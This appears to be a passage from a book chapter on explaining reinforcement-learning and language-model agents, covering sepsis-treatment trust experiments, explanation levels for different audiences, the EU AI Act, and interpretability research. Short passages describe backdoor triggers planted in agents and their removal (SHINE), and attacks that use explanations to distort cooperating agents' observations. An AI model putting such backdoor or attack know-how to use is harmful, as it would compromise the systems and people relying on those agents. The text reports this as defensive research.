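Several experiments on reliance concern sepsis, a condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its organs. Doctors treat it with fluids and with vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, but often disagree about the doses. The AI Clinician (Komorowski and colleagues, 2018) learned a treatment policy from hospital records by reinforcement learning. It groups patients into 750 states by their similarity on more than 40 measurements. Its table of Q-values is a larger version of the delivery robot's, with a row for each state and a value for each of 25 combinations of doses.

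Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, tested whether an explanation changes prescriptions more than the advice alone. They recruited 86 intensive-care doctors, who each prescribed both drugs for 16 patients on a computer. For some patients the doctors saw only the medical data. For others they also saw what other doctors had prescribed, the AI's advice, or the advice with an explanation. The table shows how far the average dose moved, in either direction, from the dose doctors chose with the medical data alone:

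| Added information | Fluids (ml per hour) | Vasopressor (µg per kg per minute) |
|---|---|---|
| Other doctors' doses | 70 | 0.04 |
| AI advice | 90 | 0.05 |
| AI advice with explanation | 85 | 0.05 |

The advice significantly changed what doctors prescribed, but adding an explanation had no further effect. On average, doctors rated the explanations' usefulness at about 2 out of 5, and those who gave higher ratings did not follow the explained advice more closely.

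The type of explanation may be part of the reason. The explanation listed the five measurements on which the patient was closest to the typical patient in the same state. This shows why the system put the patient in that state, but not why the recommended treatment is best there. Nagendran and colleagues add that the advice alone may have persuaded everyone who was open to it, and that some doctors found the listed measurements medically implausible.

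Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023), in *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, studied how clinicians use such advice. They rebuilt the AI Clinician with newer data and asked 24 intensive-care clinicians to think aloud while treating four patients, chosen because the AI's advice differed from what clinicians usually did. Each clinician treated the first patient without advice and the second with the advice in a line of text. For the third, they also saw a chart of the features that had determined the patient's state. For the fourth, they saw five treatments ranked by the AI's scores, along with how often clinicians had chosen each.

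On seven-point scales, clinicians rated the AI 0.83 points higher for usefulness and 1.08 points higher for raising their confidence with the feature chart than with text alone. But they chose the recommended treatment about 42% of the time whichever version they saw, compared with 33% without advice. Clinicians always saw the versions in the same order, so growing familiarity could explain some of the increase in ratings.

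The recordings show why the agreement rate barely moved:

- seven clinicians never let the advice affect their decisions
- three either followed it completely or rejected it
- two accepted at least part of it every time
- twelve "negotiated", for instance by giving the recommended fluids but waiting a few hours before starting a vasopressor

A measure that counts only full agreement would treat most of this negotiation as rejection.

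The feature chart also raised questions without providing the information needed to answer them. One clinician wanted to know why a low level of urea nitrogen in the blood was a reason to give fluids instead of vasopressors, found no answer, and went against the advice. The system would have had to compare the expected results of the two treatments to answer this question.

Neither experiment could measure calibrated trust, because nobody knows the best dose for these patients. If the explanations had made doctors follow the advice more often, that could have helped or harmed the patients.

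### When the advice is wrong

Researchers can avoid this problem by writing advice that they know to be dangerous. Festor, Nagendran and colleagues did this in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (2025), using a simulated hospital ward with a patient mannequin and a researcher playing the nurse. Each of 38 intensive-care doctors treated six patients. The advice was safe for four patients and recommended unsafe, extreme doses for the other two. The researchers then asked the doctors whether they would stop the recommended treatment if it were about to start automatically.

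The doctors stopped 83% of the unsafe treatments and 29% of the safe ones, a difference of 54 points. The paper's abstract compares 92% with 29%, but the 92% also counts doctors who asked for a second opinion on unsafe advice, while the 29% counts only those who stopped safe treatments. Less reassuringly, the influence of the advice on the doctors' own prescriptions, measured by the formula above, did not differ significantly between safe and unsafe advice.

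It is unclear whether the explanations helped, because every doctor saw them. The screen showed four kinds of explanation: how much better the recommended action's Q-value was than those of the alternatives, the predicted change in the risk of death, the five most important features, and the three training cases that had most influenced the advice.

*Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) analysed where 19 of these doctors looked. On average, they fixated on the AI's screen 962 times when the advice was unsafe and 704 times when it was safe. Almost all the extra attention went to the recommendation. They looked at the explanations only slightly more (94 fixations compared with 75), and the sample was too small to tell whether this difference was real. The doctors may have had little need for an explanation because they recognised extreme doses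 from their own training.

Ordinary mistakes are harder to spot. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, gave 228 physicians advice on difficult cases. The system did not use reinforcement learning, and the experiment compared ways of presenting advice, not explanations. But it shows what people do with advice that is often poor. Five experts had rated every possible treatment beforehand, so the researchers could count how often physicians chose one with the top rating:

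| Decisions | Top-rated treatment chosen |
|---|---|
| Following every recommendation (estimated) | 31.8% |
| Physicians without advice | 47.1% |
| Physicians with one recommended treatment | 56.3% |
| Physicians with two or three options to consider | 47.9% |
| Physicians with options to avoid | 42.9% |

Physicians who saw one recommendation did much better than they would have by always following it. They also did better than physicians without advice, but the difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.077).

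A recommendation made physicians more likely to choose exactly that treatment (26.8% compared with 8.0%), and this increase did not differ significantly between good and poor advice. However, when the advice was poor, they tended to choose a neighbouring treatment, such as the same fluids with a different vasopressor plan, whereas they did this less often than physicians without advice when it was good. Their calibration therefore showed in how they adapted the advice, and counting only accepted and rejected recommendations would not show this.

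### Reported trust in local and global explanations

The experiment on CausalXRL measured only reported trust. Zhang and colleagues recruited eight people with at least seven years' experience of strategy games and showed them two kinds of causal graph. The global graph covers all recorded games, while a local causal model shows how strongly the numbers of different units affect one another in one situation. Participants rated statements from 1 to 5:

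| Statement | Global graph | Local causal model |
|---|---|---|
| The explanations helped me understand the agents | 4.50 | 4.63 |
| I was satisfied with the explanations | 4.00 | 4.50 |
| They contained enough information | 3.75 | 4.38 |
| I am confident the agents will act as explained | Not asked | 4.38 |
| I can anticipate the agents' next moves | Not asked | 4.00 |
| The explanations are consistent with the agents' strategies | Not asked | 4.75 |

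With eight people, the difference in the first row amounts to one person answering one point higher. The ratings can't show which kind of graph people trust more, because the last three statements covered only the local models. These statements are also about whether the explanations match the agents' behaviour, not whether that behaviour is good, so a player who could see that an agent was about to make a mistake might agree with all three.

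In a prediction task, all eight participants answered correctly with a local model, but only four did with SHAP scores and access to earlier states of the game. Four people therefore did better with the local model, and none did worse. If the two conditions were equally helpful, all four would do better in the same condition one time in eight, which is too often to rule out chance. Zhang and colleagues say they did not design the study for statistical comparisons. A sample of this size is more useful for finding problems. For example, one expert thought two arrows contradicted each other until the experimenter helped them see that the arrows showed a trade-off between two types of unit.

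A larger study compares local and global explanations, but not for reinforcement learning. Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, showed 128 people charts explaining predictions such as credit risk, with and without text written by a language model. The text raised reported trust by 0.26 points out of 5 for both local and global charts, though people may still have trusted one kind of chart more than the other. The study did not test whether people trusted correct predictions more than wrong ones.

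Other research on explainable AI doesn't settle the question either. In *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, Ziadeh and Knoche (2025) report that descriptions of a whole model increased trust and reduced blind acceptance of its advice in some studies but had no effect in others.

### Which levels researchers have tested for calibrated trust

State-level explanations have the most direct evidence, which comes from the driving experiment by Huang and colleagues. It shows that people calibrated their trust between two agents, but does not show the same for single decisions. The closest test of feature-level explanations is the Breakout experiment, which also asked people to pick the sounder agent. The sepsis experiments measured ratings and reliance.

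None of the experiments described here tested whether model-level explanations lead to calibrated trust. Minecraft players thought more highly of a robot that displayed its decision trees, but this finding concerns only their attitude toward the robot. When explanations compared actions, clinicians who saw the ranked treatments agreed with the AI about as often as those who saw only text, and nobody could determine which clinicians were right.

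A direct test would be to give people an agent with a known fault, vary the explanation, and record when they take over. Suppose the delivery robot wrongly sets off when its battery is low and the corridor is clear, but otherwise acts as before. Its exact decision tree would show this fault to anyone who read it. A summary of the two scenes with a person ahead would show only correct decisions, so it could lead people to trust the robot in the situation where they should take over.

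## Who needs which level?

The faulty robot's decision tree would help someone deciding whether to buy the robot. The tree would be little use to a supervisor who has a few seconds to stop the robot, or to a customer who wants to know why one parcel came late.

In *Transparency in Agentic AI*, Raza, Radwan and colleagues list end users, developers, auditors, regulators and third parties as the people who need transparency. Which explanation someone needs depends more on their question than on their job title. The same doctor may ask whether to follow one recommendation and later ask whether the hospital should keep the system. Saulières designed his taxonomy with this in mind, so that readers can look up methods by what they want explained.

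### A caller who waited for an ambulance

Suppose an agent recommends which ambulance to send to each emergency call, and a human dispatcher makes the final choice. A woman with a broken wrist waits 40 minutes and later learns that another ambulance was five minutes away. She asks why it didn't come, and whether she has grounds to complain.

A feature-level explanation could tell her that the main reason was the symptoms on record, and that the agent would have recommended the nearest ambulance if she had reported chest pain. She can then check whether the call handler recorded her symptoms correctly. But the agent also takes into account what may happen next, which her own details don't show. Suppose these were its Q-values:

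| Ambulance | Benefit to her | Benefit to later callers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest | 9 | 4 | 13 |
| Further away | 7 | 8 | 15 |

The agent recommended sending the caller a more distant ambulance because keeping the nearest one free gave later callers 4 points and took only 2 away from her. She may well want to dispute that trade-off. Reward decomposition would show it to her, but a list of features from her call would not.

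The ambulance service might instead give her a general description, such as "the system sends the nearest ambulance to the most serious cases". This could be true of nearly every call without explaining hers.

Some complaints concern a long series of decisions. Suppose a teaching program gives a pupil easier exercises all year, and she then fails an exam. Her parents first need a state-level explanation to find out which of several hundred choices did most to hold her back. They need that answer before it is worth asking which features led to the choice.

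### A supervisor who can step in

When the faulty robot sets off down a clear corridor with a low battery, its supervisor has to decide whether to let it continue. The feature-level explanation is that the robot set off because nobody was ahead. This explanation is faithful to the robot and sounds sensible, but the supervisor needs to know whether the battery will last. Feature scores had the same weakness in Gozlan and Goldman's traffic experiment, where they did not reveal the blocked lane.

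Comparing what will happen if the robot goes with what will happen if it charges would answer the supervisor's question, provided the comparison doesn't rely on the robot's own estimates. If the robot sets off because its estimate of the reward for going is too high, its reward bars will show a high value for Go and make the mistake look justified. The supervisor therefore needs independent information, such as a simulation or the distance to the charger.

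In their survey of AI support for data analysis, Ziadeh and Knoche note that almost all studies include local explanations, because people need them to accept or reject a recommendation. They also warn that overloaded users may accept everything or stop using the system. A supervisor should therefore learn about the robot's weak spots in advance, from its decision tree or from a set of critical states that includes its mistakes. During the work, people can probably use no more than a short comparison of the likely outcomes.

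### An expert judging the strategy

The head of an intensive-care unit must decide whether her colleagues should use a system that recommends drug doses. She wants to know whether it recommends what a good doctor would, and especially whether it waits too long before recommending drugs to raise patients' blood pressure. A model-level explanation could answer this, for example a set of rules with the share of cases in which the system follows each one.

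A chart of the features behind one recommendation lets her check that every measurement is medically relevant. It doesn't answer her question, though, because a system can use the right measurements and still start the drug too late.

Ziadeh and Knoche report that people with more domain knowledge rely more on global explanations and less on local ones, because they can judge a single case from the raw data. This fits the sepsis simulation, in which doctors rejected most of the dangerous advice while paying little extra attention to the explanations. However, Ziadeh and Knoche cite only one study for the claim, and their literature overview does not mark that study as having tested domain experts. Experts may still need local explanations when they disagree with the system, as one clinician in another sepsis study did.

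Expertise seems to affect what people can do with an explanation more than which level they need. People with computing experience benefited more from the same decision tree, and a status text that helped novice Minecraft players slowed down experts. The kind of expertise also matters. Ziadeh and Knoche distinguish knowledge of the subject, of data analysis and of AI. The head of intensive care can judge a rule about doses but may be unable to interpret a probe of the network's activations.

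### Narratives for users, details for developers

Cheng and colleagues divide people more simply, into users and developers. They suggest that users need narratives about the agent's goals and strategy. People who don't know a game can't tell why a highlighted feature matters, and people shown critical states have to study many frames and work out the strategy themselves. Developers need detailed explanations they can act on, such as an analysis of the network's internal activity that points to a design flaw.

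The suggestion about users is a proposal for future research, and the existing evidence for it is mixed. In the studies of the self-driving car and SySLLM, people preferred plain text, but their answers were no better with it.

"Users" is also too broad, since it includes the caller, the supervisor and the head of intensive care. A narrative can express any of the three levels. "The robot charged because its battery was low", "its most important decision was to turn back" and "it always charges when its battery is low" are equally easy to read but answer different questions.

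The advice about developers is more convincing, because a developer who has found a fault still has to decide what to change.

### A developer looking for a fault

Cheng and colleagues describe how Guo and colleagues repaired an agent that was losing a simulated game in which one figure tries to run past another. Its opponent confused it with odd movements, such as pretending to fall. The researchers compared lost games with won ones to find the moments when the trick worked. They then hid the misleading movements from the agent at those moments, and it won significantly more often. The state-level explanation showed when to intervene, but the researchers also had to know which part of the observation to hide.

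A developer who studies a readable copy of an agent's policy can look for a fault that the agent doesn't have. VIPER's decision tree for Pong, for example, had a fault that the original network didn't. A list of critical moments isn't enough either, because the agent may have acted correctly in all of them.

Developers can also ask other people for corrections. Cheng and colleagues describe a method in which people, who needn't be experts, watch a failure and specify which action the agent should have taken and which it must avoid. The agent then trains again with these corrections. But people have to find the critical steps themselves and write rules for them, which is difficult when there are many possible actions. A state-level explanation could show them the critical steps.

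### From policy to moment to feature

A developer can also use the three levels one after another. With the faulty robot, the search might go like this:

1. The decision tree shows that the robot goes whenever nobody is ahead, whatever its battery level.
2. Recorded runs show which of these trips ended with a flat battery, and replaying them with different actions shows the last moment at which turning back would have helped.
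3. Feature scores for that moment show that switching the battery reading changes nothing, while adding a person makes the robot charge.

The robot does respond to its battery level when a person is ahead, so the sensor works. The developer can therefore examine the training, where the robot may rarely have run out of charge in an empty corridor.

After an accident, the developer already knows which run to examine and can start with the moment it went wrong. But an automatic search for important moments would probably miss this fault, because the state where it occurs has one of the smallest gaps between action values in the original Q-table.

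*SHINE*, another method in the survey by Cheng and colleagues, repairs agents that have a backdoor, a pattern that an attacker planted during training to make the agent misbehave whenever the pattern appears. SHINE first finds the states in which the pattern is probably active, then the features that matter to the agent's decisions in all of them. It treats these features as the trigger and retrains the agent to resist it while still performing well in normal conditions. Averaging feature scores over every state would probably hide a rare trigger among the features that matter in normal behaviour.

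Errors accumulate in such a sequence. Suppose the tree describes the relevant behaviour correctly 90% of the time, the search finds the right moment 80% of the time, and the feature scores are right 80% of the time. If the errors are independent, all three are right only about 58% of the time (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.8). Developers should therefore test each step, for example by changing the situation and checking whether the agent reacts as expected.

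Liu and Zhu (2025), in *UTILITY*, use an explanation to improve an agent automatically. They explain why the agent falls short of the best possible policy by identifying its mistakes. Their explanation has a high-level and a low-level part, which do not correspond to the policy, moment and feature levels. Both parts feed into an optimisation problem with two layers:

- the outer layer uses the high-level explanation to adjust the reward, so that the resulting policy earns as much of the original reward as possible
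- the inner layer trains a policy on the adjusted reward, under constraints that come from the low-level explanation

For the faulty robot, the outer layer might add a reward for charging in time, and the inner layer might limit how often the robot can set off with a low battery. If the extra reward is too small, the robot will still set off, and if it is too large, the robot will never leave the charger. The outer layer adjusts the size of the extra reward by checking how well the resulting policy does on the original reward.

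According to Cheng and colleagues, the algorithm provably reaches the best solution to this problem, and it outperformed leading alternatives in simulated robot-control tasks. This is evidence that the explanations contain information useful for training, but it doesn't show whether a person could understand the agent's mistakes from them.

### An auditor approving the robots

A hospital's safety officer has to approve 20 delivery robots and wants to know whether any of them could ever drive at a person. She needs an explanation that covers every state. A decision tree that controls the robots or a shield that blocks the dangerous action would provide one, because software can check either completely.

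A tree that only imitates the robots' network would be wrong about 1,000 of the fleet's decisions every day if it agreed with the network 99% of the time and each robot made 5,000 decisions a day. It would still look just as convincing on paper. A summary of critical moments could also mislead her, because the robots may act correctly in every scene she watches but make mistakes in others. If the robots use cameras, she also needs tests of the network that detects people.

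Some of what she needs may be unsafe to publish. Cheng and colleagues describe an attack on a team of cooperating agents. Researchers used feature-level explanations to decide how to distort one agent's observations, and the whole team then did much worse. Attacks that target critical moments also do more damage when the explanations used to plan them are more faithful.

### What the EU AI Act requires

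The European Union's AI Act covers the affected person, the operator and the authorities in separate articles. It doesn't prescribe a method of explanation, so matching its requirements to the levels involves some interpretation.

Under the amended Article 86, as given in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), affected people can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" from the deployer, which is the organisation that uses the system. The right applies if a decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them and they consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The decision must also rest on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III of the Act, which includes systems for recruitment, credit scoring and emergency dispatch.

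In an Austrian legal opinion, *Wissenschaftliches Rechtsgutachten zur Erläuterungspflicht nach Art. 86 KI-VO*, Wendehorst and Dorffner (2025) conclude that the right covers any use of a system that can substantially influence the result. The woman with the broken wrist could therefore rely on this right even though a dispatcher made the final choice. They also point to a recital in the Act under which the explanation should give people a basis for exercising their rights.

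The deployer has to explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. No technical explanation of the agent can establish that role, so the ambulance service would have to say what the dispatcher saw and whether he could choose differently. A faithful feature-level explanation of that one decision could cover the main elements, together with reward decomposition if the agent weighed the caller's interests against other people's. A general description of the policy would be enough only if it were exact and the service showed how it applied to her call.

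Article 86 excludes safety components in road traffic and utilities, so a driver held up by an agent that controls traffic lights for safety would probably have no right to an explanation under it. It also excludes systems that are high-risk only because they belong to regulated products such as medical devices. A patient may therefore have no right under the article to an explanation of a dose recommendation.

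Other articles set out the duties of the provider, usually the company that develops the system, to deployers and authorities. Article 13 requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret their output and use it appropriately, and to come with instructions that cover their limitations. Article 14 requires that the people who oversee a system can understand its limitations and override or stop it. A comparison of consequences would help these overseers interpret a single recommendation. To understand the system's limitations, they would need a model-level explanation or a set of critical states that includes the agent's mistakes.

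Article 11 requires technical documentation that allows the authorities to assess whether a system complies with the Act. The documentation has to cover the system's general logic and what it is designed to optimise, which for a reinforcement learning agent is its reward. The authorities therefore need model-level information, and even good explanations of a few decisions would not replace it.

Most of these duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amendment from July 2026, postponed the part of the Act that contains Articles 11, 13 and 14. According to the official text on EUR-Lex, that part applies from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to regulated products. The same delay affects the deployer's duty to tell people that it is using a high-risk system to make decisions about them, so until then those people may not know to ask about it.

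It is less clear whether Article 86 applies yet. It belongs to a chapter that the amendment did not postpone, and Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* says the Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026. By the article's wording, the right therefore already exists. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define those systems were postponed. The amended Article 111 also exempts operators of high-risk systems that were in use before the new date, unless the design changes significantly afterwards. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* has no entry for Article 86.

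The right will probably have little practical effect before 2 December 2027. For an older system at a public ambulance service, it may have none until 2 August 2030, the deadline for systems intended for public authorities. Some people can already rely on data protection law. Wendehorst and Dorffner note that, since a 2023 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice, that law's rules on automated decisions also cover a credit score if a lender's decision depends heavily on it. They think this removed much of the need for a separate right.

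Regulators can already demand explanations in some cases. The amendment lets the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises certain AI systems, order operators to explain their systems and give access to them.

### Matching questions to levels

| Question | Level | Who asks | Main way it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why did the system decide this about me? | Feature level for that decision, with reward decomposition | Person affected | It leaves out the interests of others that the agent took into account |
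| Which of many decisions did the most harm? | State level | Person affected, investigator | It marks a moment that predicted the outcome but that no choice could have changed |
| Should I accept this decision? | Comparison of what each action would lead to | Operator | It relies on the agent's own mistaken estimates |
| Is this a good strategy? | Model level | Domain expert | It describes typical cases and misses the exceptions |
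| What should I change? | State level, then feature level | Developer | An error in the first step sends the search to the wrong place |
| Could the system ever do something dangerous? | Model level, in a form that software can check | Auditor or regulator | It describes an imitation of the policy instead of the policy in use |

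## Do the three levels still work for language-model agents?

Many of the agents people now use are language models that browse the web, write code or give advice. People ask the same questions about them as about other agents, and the three levels still separate these questions: which information led to an action, where a task went wrong, and whether the agent generally works sensibly. But anyone explaining a language model first has to choose what counts as one decision. Everything the model writes also becomes part of its input, so features and states overlap.

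### What counts as one decision

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. As Cheng and colleagues explain, reinforcement learning treats this as a sequence of decisions. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the policy is the network that computes the probabilities. The reward often comes only when the answer is complete, for example if a calculation is correct.

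Few people want to know why a model chose one token. Suppose a language model controls the delivery robot. It reads the battery level and a description of the corridor, writes a few sentences of reasoning, and then calls one of three tools: Go, Wait or Charge. An explanation could use any of four units:

| Unit | State | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Token | All the text so far | The next word or part of a word |
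| Sentence | The text up to the last full stop | The next step of reasoning |
| Tool call | The instructions, earlier calls and their results | Go, Wait or Charge |
| Whole task | The request to deliver a parcel | The complete run |

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) report in *Thought Anchors* that a model's average response to a maths problem had 4,208 tokens in 144 sentences. Such a response could count as 4,208 decisions, 144 or one. They chose sentences as the unit of analysis because a token is rarely a complete step of reasoning, while a paragraph can mix several. For an agent that acts in the world, the tool call is often the better unit, because the agent affects people through its actions, not through the text it writes along the way.

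The word "feature" is just as ambiguous. It can mean a token, a line of the instructions or a whole document, and researchers who study a model's internals also use it for patterns of activity inside the network.

Many older explanations need Q-values. Language models compute probabilities for tokens but usually have no Q-values for tool calls, so HIGHLIGHTS can't measure the gap between the best and worst call. However, language models are easy to restart. Researchers can copy the text up to any point and let the model continue from there, whereas a robot needs a simulator. This works less well once the agent has sent an email or deleted a file, because copying the text doesn't undo those actions. Raza and colleagues find that methods designed for single predictions work poorly for such agents, with large gaps for tool use, memory and groups of agents.

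### Which part of the context mattered

Researchers can remove one part of the context at a time and measure how the probability of an action changes, much as they blur parts of a game screen. If the probability that the robot's model calls Charge falls from 95% to 20% when they remove the line "battery: 12%", that line clearly influenced the decision.

In a long context, the same information often appears several times. An earlier tool result may include the battery level, and the model may have written "the battery is low" in its reasoning. Removing the original line then doesn't change the decision, although the robot would not have charged without the information. Two redundant battery sensors caused the same problem, and Shapley values solve it only by testing combinations of inputs. A text of 144 sentences has about 10⁴³ combinations, and even testing the removal of each pair would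 take 10,296 runs. An agent that works for hours accumulates far more text.

The most influential line may also be one the model wrote itself. If the robot called Charge because the previous line was "I should charge", the feature-level explanation is correct but leaves out why the model wrote that line.

Bogdan and colleagues measured how sentences in a response depend on earlier ones. They blocked the model's attention, the mechanism it uses to draw on earlier text, to one sentence at a time and recorded how much the probabilities of later tokens changed. They compared this with a second method, which replaces the sentence and lets the model continue. The two methods agreed in direction in 19 of 20 responses, but the average correlation was only 0.20, rising to 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. Some disagreement is expected, because blocking attention measures only direct effects,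 while replacement also includes indirect ones. Still, the two methods would often lead a developer to pick out different sentences. Blocking attention also puts the model in a condition that did not occur in training.

An explanation that looks sensible may not reflect anything the model has learned. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) recall an experiment in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. The standard analysis of the time found activity that seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs. Méloux and colleagues argue that AI research has the same problem because several popular methods, including feature attribution, can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. A developer can check for this by running the method on an untrained copy of the model. If the parts it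 highlights look just as reasonable, the original result is not evidence of what the trained model has learned.

### Which sentence decided the answer

At the state level, the simplest way to find the decisive sentence in a model's reasoning is to stop the model after each sentence, make it answer, and see when the answer changes. Bogdan and colleagues tried this and found that calculations seemed to matter most. But a calculation may only carry out an earlier plan, in which case the model would have reached the same result anyway.

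Their main method tests this by letting the model continue. For each sentence, it has four steps:

1. Cut the text just before the sentence and let the model finish its response 100 times.
2. Cut the text just after the sentence and do the same.
3. From the first set, discard the responses in which the new sentence means much the same as the original.
4. Measure how far the final answers in the two sets differ.

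The measure is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which SARFA also uses:

importance = D(answers with a different sentence ‖ answers with the original sentence)

Suppose the robot's model writes "I should check how far the charger is" and then calls Charge in 90 of 100 continuations and Wait in the other 10. When a different sentence replaces this one, the model calls each half the time. The importance of the original sentence is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51. The importance would be zero if the split had stayed at 90 and 10 after the replacement.

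StateMask, the older counterpart, replaces actions with random ones. A random sentence would probably derail any response, so Bogdan and colleagues use alternatives the model might have written. Their importance scores therefore measure the difference a sentence made compared with the model's other likely choices.

They applied the method to ten difficult maths problems that a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1 solved between 25% and 75% of the time. For each problem, they analysed one correct and one incorrect response. Sentences that set out a plan, or that expressed doubt and went back over earlier work, had more influence on the answer than recalled facts or calculations, although calculations were the most common type, at about a third of all sentences.

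In one problem, the model had to work out how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first reasoned that each of the five digits needs four binary digits, which gives 20. The correct answer is 19, because the binary form of the first digit begins with a zero that doesn't count. The expected accuracy fell steadily from the sixth sentence to the twelfth, then rose sharply at the thirteenth, where the model set out to convert the number to decimal first. Demanding an immediate answer at that point would not have revealed this rise, because the model had not yet done the calculation.

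Evidence from inside the model supports a similar conclusion. Some attention heads, the units that determine which earlier text the model draws on, concentrate on a few earlier sentences, mostly plans, doubts and checks. Disabling those heads reduced accuracy more than disabling randomly chosen ones. However, the attention a sentence received correlated only weakly with its importance (0.22), and a sentence's position in the response also affects this measure.

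The finding that plans matter most comes from twenty responses to maths problems, which can't show that it holds for other kinds of work. Bogdan and colleagues call their work preliminary and note that it doesn't fully handle answers that the model could reach in several ways. If the robot's model would have mentioned the low battery in its next sentence anyway, the sentence that first mentioned it would get a low score. The method also takes a lot of computation, since an average response could require over 14,000 continuations.

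### Which step made the task fail

When an agent fails, its developer wants to find the mistake, which may not be the most influential step. In the binary problem, the most influential sentence kept the answer from being wrong. Finding the mistake is harder when several language models share a task, for example when one plans, one browses the web and one reads files.

In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark called Who&When from the failures of 127 such systems. Three experts labelled 184 failures with the agent and the step responsible. This took them 84 hours in total, and they were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels before discussing them.

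Zhang and colleagues call an error decisive if correcting it would have turned the failure into a success, and they look for the earliest such error. One weakness is that the definition also assumes the agents' later actions are corrected. Suppose the robot first takes a slightly longer corridor and later drives past the charger and runs flat. Correcting everything from the first mistake onwards also removes the second, so the harmless detour would count as decisive. In practice, the experts chose the mistake they considered most responsible for the failure, which is sensible but makes the labels partly a matter of judgement.

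The researchers then asked GPT-4o to find the agent and the step in three ways. It read the whole log at once, read it step by step until it saw a mistake, or repeatedly decided which half of the log contained the mistake. The table averages the results over two kinds of system, with and without access to the correct answer to the task:

| Method | Correct agent | Correct step |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 20.6% | 11.6% |
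| Whole log at once | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| Repeated halving | 40.5% | 13.6% |
| Step by step | 32.1% | 14.2% |

Different methods are best at identifying the agent and the step. A model that reads the whole log can compare the agents, but it tends to mistake where in the log things happened. On the hand-built system, finding the agent first and then checking only that agent's steps raised step accuracy to 12.3%, from 7.9% with the step-by-step method alone, but used 70% more tokens. On the longest logs, with 93 to 130 steps, all three methods almost never found the correct step.

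Developers can still learn from such results by combining them across many failures. In the hand-built system, all three methods correctly identified the web-browsing agent as the one that made the most decisive errors, even though they were often wrong about individual failures.

GPT-4o is now far behind the leading models, so these scores are a poor guide to what an automated search could achieve in late 2026. The task has changed little. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) still looks for the earliest step that caused the failure and reports the same two kinds of accuracy. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) reports a much more encouraging result for the coarser task of sorting failures into categories. The best of four automated judges reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.76 against human labels, where 0 is the agreement expected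 by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If chance alone would produce 20% agreement, a kappa of 0.76 would mean agreeing about 81% of the time. But a category such as "planning error" doesn't show which step to change.

Sometimes no agent made the decisive mistake. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* describes a chain in which a search returns outdated information, the planner makes a reasonable but wrong plan from it, another agent carries out the plan correctly, and a checker notices the problem too late. A faulty test can also make a correct action look like a failure. The book recommends first ruling out such faults by running the same agent in a changed environment, and recording the cause as unresolved if the evidence fits several explanations. Asking more language models to read the same log doesn't settle the cause, but a developer can get better evidence by correcting the suspected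 step and rerunning the task from there.

### Looking inside the model

The increase in scale affects model-level explanations most. A modern language model is too large to copy into a readable decision tree, so researchers study its activations instead, as they have done for agents that play Sokoban and chess.

*Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models* (Demircan, Saanum and colleagues, 2024) examines how Llama 3 70B learns by trial and error within a single prompt. In each round of a simple game, Llama chose left or right twice and then received a reward. With the earlier rounds in its prompt, it often found the best strategy. Its choices fitted Q-learning better than a rule that considers only immediate rewards, and far better than a rule that repeats earlier choices.

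Q-learning corrects its estimates in proportion to the temporal-difference error, the gap between the agent's estimate of the return and its new estimate one step later. Suppose the delivery robot starts with an estimate of 10, receives no reward on the first step, and meets a person, so that its best action is now worth 7. With γ = 0.9, the error is 0 + 0.9 × 7 − 10 = −3.7, which is negative because the new estimate is lower than the first.

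The researchers looked for such a signal by training sparse autoencoders, networks that reconstruct a long list of activations from a few components. They found a component whose correlation with the temporal-difference error was 0.58. When they switched it off, Llama played worse and less like a Q-learner. Switching off the component least related to the error did not make its play less like Q-learning. In a second task, Llama predicted the moves of a Q-learning agent in a grid. Switching off four components correlated with the error made its predictions clearly worse, while switching off four unrelated ones made little difference.

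Sparse autoencoders can give plausible explanations even of random networks, so the correlation alone would be weak evidence. The changes in behaviour and the comparison with other learning rules make the finding much stronger. However, the autoencoders work only for the task on which the researchers trained them. Llama had also learned to predict text, not to maximise a reward, so the experiment shows how a language model can learn from rewards described in its prompt, but not what reinforcement learning changes inside a model. Cheng and colleagues regard the latter as an open problem.

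Attempts to explain a model completely have run into difficulties. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far*, different teams produced different maps of the same model, and components were vaguer than their labels. For example, a component that seemed to stand for "God" might respond to any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering towards more immediate problems.

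Anthropic's team announced a similar change a year later. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the team's main aim had been to explain models fully by breaking them into understandable parts. It now focuses more on work that could improve safety within about 18 months, such as finding the causes of unwanted behaviour and monitoring models by inspecting their activations. Lindsey considers such monitoring more urgent because, as models become more capable, people may catch fewer problems by reading what the models write.

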